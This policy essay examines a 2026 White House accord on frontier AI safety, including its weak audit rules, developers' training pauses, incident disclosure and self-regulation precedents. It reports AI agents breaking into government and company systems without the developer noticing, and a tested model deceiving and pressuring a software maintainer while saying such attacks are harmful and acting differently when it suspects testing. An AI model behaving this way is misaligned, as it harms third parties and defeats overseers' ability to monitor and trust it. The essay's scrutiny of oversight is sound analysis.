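| What each company will do | By | Who does it |
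|---|---|---|
| Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Its own staff |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A firm it chooses |
| Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The company |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The company |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Its own directors |

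The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a board committee could meet in January without an audit report. It also contains no safety standards that specify results a model must achieve. The companies will write those standards themselves.

The accord also does not say who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help a developer design its controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) fears that careless competitors will undercut firms that do the work properly. Desai runs an audit company, and both would profit from rules about who can audit, but anyone can confirm from the text the companies signed that it leaves these questions open.

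Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for a breach but didn't say what they would be. According to Görgen's critical commentary on the accord, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Existing law might fill part of the gap, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It could act against a developer that announced an audit and never commissioned one, but a developer that hired a lenient auditor and did the minimum would have broken no promise.

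In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the arrangement a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The companies haven't yet reached their first deadline, so the best evidence on who is right is what they have done without an accord.

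### Are developers willing to stop?

Developers have stopped work on frontier models several times. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. Sam Altman told CNBC the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

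*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now requires a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer who claims that a model can't escape from its test environment would have to list the ways it could get out and show, with test results, why each one fails. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The method forces people to state their assumptions, and other dangerous industries have used it for decades. But OpenAI both makes the argument and decides whether it is convincing.

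Anthropic's delay in training its next model is better evidence of a willingness to slow down than OpenAI's two training pauses. OpenAI paused only after its agents had done something they shouldn't have, while Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, in The Next Web. This doubled the model's failure rate, but the previous version had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking. It then published the weights, so other people can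 try to train the missing knowledge back in.

These cases show that developers sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but the sacrifices were modest. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. The cases don't show whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

There is also evidence of companies putting speed first. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during tests. According to Görgen's account of the report, managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If this is accurate, people inside OpenAI had the knowledge that Sacks says developers have, but managers gave priority to the company's commercial schedule.

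OpenAI's written policies allow for this kind of competitive pressure. In April 2025, the company revised its safety framework to say that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to check first that the overall risk wouldn't rise much, and to remain more careful than the rival. Even with these conditions, the standard depends partly on what the least careful competitor does.

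An earlier promise by OpenAI shows how hard it can be to hold a company to a numerical commitment. In July 2023 OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year.

### Can they control what they build?

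A developer can want to be careful and still fail. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents broke into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. OpenAI has confirmed the intrusions but didn't notice them at the time. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. In June another of the company's agents got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later disclosed.

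Anthropic has also reported that its agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times. Görgen writes that OpenAI admitted a new intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards. The date suggests that this intrusion led to OpenAI's second pause.

These intrusions undermine the claim that developers know their systems best, because for a time Transluce knew more than OpenAI about what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI certainly knows more about how it trained them.

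OpenAI has since become more careful. It reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models constantly test the barriers around them for weaknesses. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone has to notice a problem before giving that order. Nobody at OpenAI knew the agents were on the Commerce Department's website, so nobody would have ordered a halt.

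A government can make similar mistakes. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

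AISI then replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A developer who judged the model by its answers would have thought it safer than it was.

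Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement would remain if a model believed the situation was real. Public testers also face this problem, and the July test is a reason to be strict with them as well as with developers. It doesn't support the idea that developers already have their models under control.

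### Would anyone know if they failed?

Outsiders can rely on a company's own reports only if the company notices its failures and then discloses them. In the Medicare case, the problem was disclosure. By Görgen's account, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, it left the case off a list of incidents published with its new incident-reporting protocol. OpenAI has apologised.

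An independent search can show roughly how much a company misses. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If a company's monitors find *a* incidents, an outside laboratory finds *b*, and *c* of them are on both lists, the total number is approximately

N = a × b / c

Suppose a company finds 20 incidents and an outside laboratory finds 5, 2 of which were already on the company's list. The company seems to catch two incidents in five, so there were probably about 50 in all, and it missed about 30. This estimate assumes that the laboratory is as likely to find an incident the company caught as one it missed, which won't be exactly true. But if nobody else is looking, no such estimate is possible, and a company with poor monitoring appears to have an excellent record because it finds few incidents.

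Companies therefore need to give outsiders access, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff can talk to them. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that Korbak was told the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

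OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company needs to protect its secrets, even from people with good intentions, and nobody outside has seen enough of the evidence to judge who is right. But colleagues will decide for themselves how risky it is to tell an evaluator too much. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. An auditor under the White House accord will depend on talking to these colleagues.

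Before the accord, seven companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that these commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Nine more companies joined later. Researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using public information up to the end of 2024.

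The average score was only a little over half. OpenAI did best, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security could still score zero if it had said nothing about it. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them.

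The results also show the limits of such scores. OpenAI had the best record of documented compliance in 2024 but was responsible for the most serious known incidents of 2026. It often tested its models and published information about them, as it had committed to do in 2023, but a company can publish a thorough report on a model and still lose track of its AI agents.

Publishing everything would be unwise, since the details of a company's defences would help anyone trying to steal its models. Other industries deal with this by letting auditors see confidential records and publish only their conclusions. That is the best argument for the White House accord, and also why the missing rules about auditors matter so much. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and state clearly what they didn't examine. Companies could accept all of these conditions now, without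 a law.

### What happened when other industries tried it

The best-studied example of industry self-regulation comes from chemical manufacturing. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed every member of their main trade association to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other hazards. For more than a decade the association did not require outside audits, and it did little to punish members that performed badly.

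In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly. The most likely explanation is that a company could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing very little. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared similar plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

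But the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. On this reading, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest and did nothing for anyone else. AI developers have a similar mix of incentives. They have strong reasons to stop an agent from wrecking their own servers, but weaker reasons to find out whether it has accessed someone else's.

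Accelerationists can point to a more successful example. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit and grade every nuclear plant in the country, and the institute shares each plant's grade at a meeting of the companies' chief executives. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited it with greatly improving safety. The companies cooperated because another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. The institute was also backed by a government regulator that could shut a plant down.

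The leading AI developers may be trying to build something similar. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include deciding how companies should report incidents. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the developers would have to create it without the government. Görgen objects that a company that reported the Medicare intrusion late would be helping to write the reporting rules.

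That objection alone isn't decisive, because the nuclear institute's founders included the owner of Three Mile Island. A bigger difference is that the electricity companies mostly sold power in separate territories, so they could share embarrassing lessons without losing customers to one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers, and no regulator yet has clear power to shut down a developer that ignores its peers.
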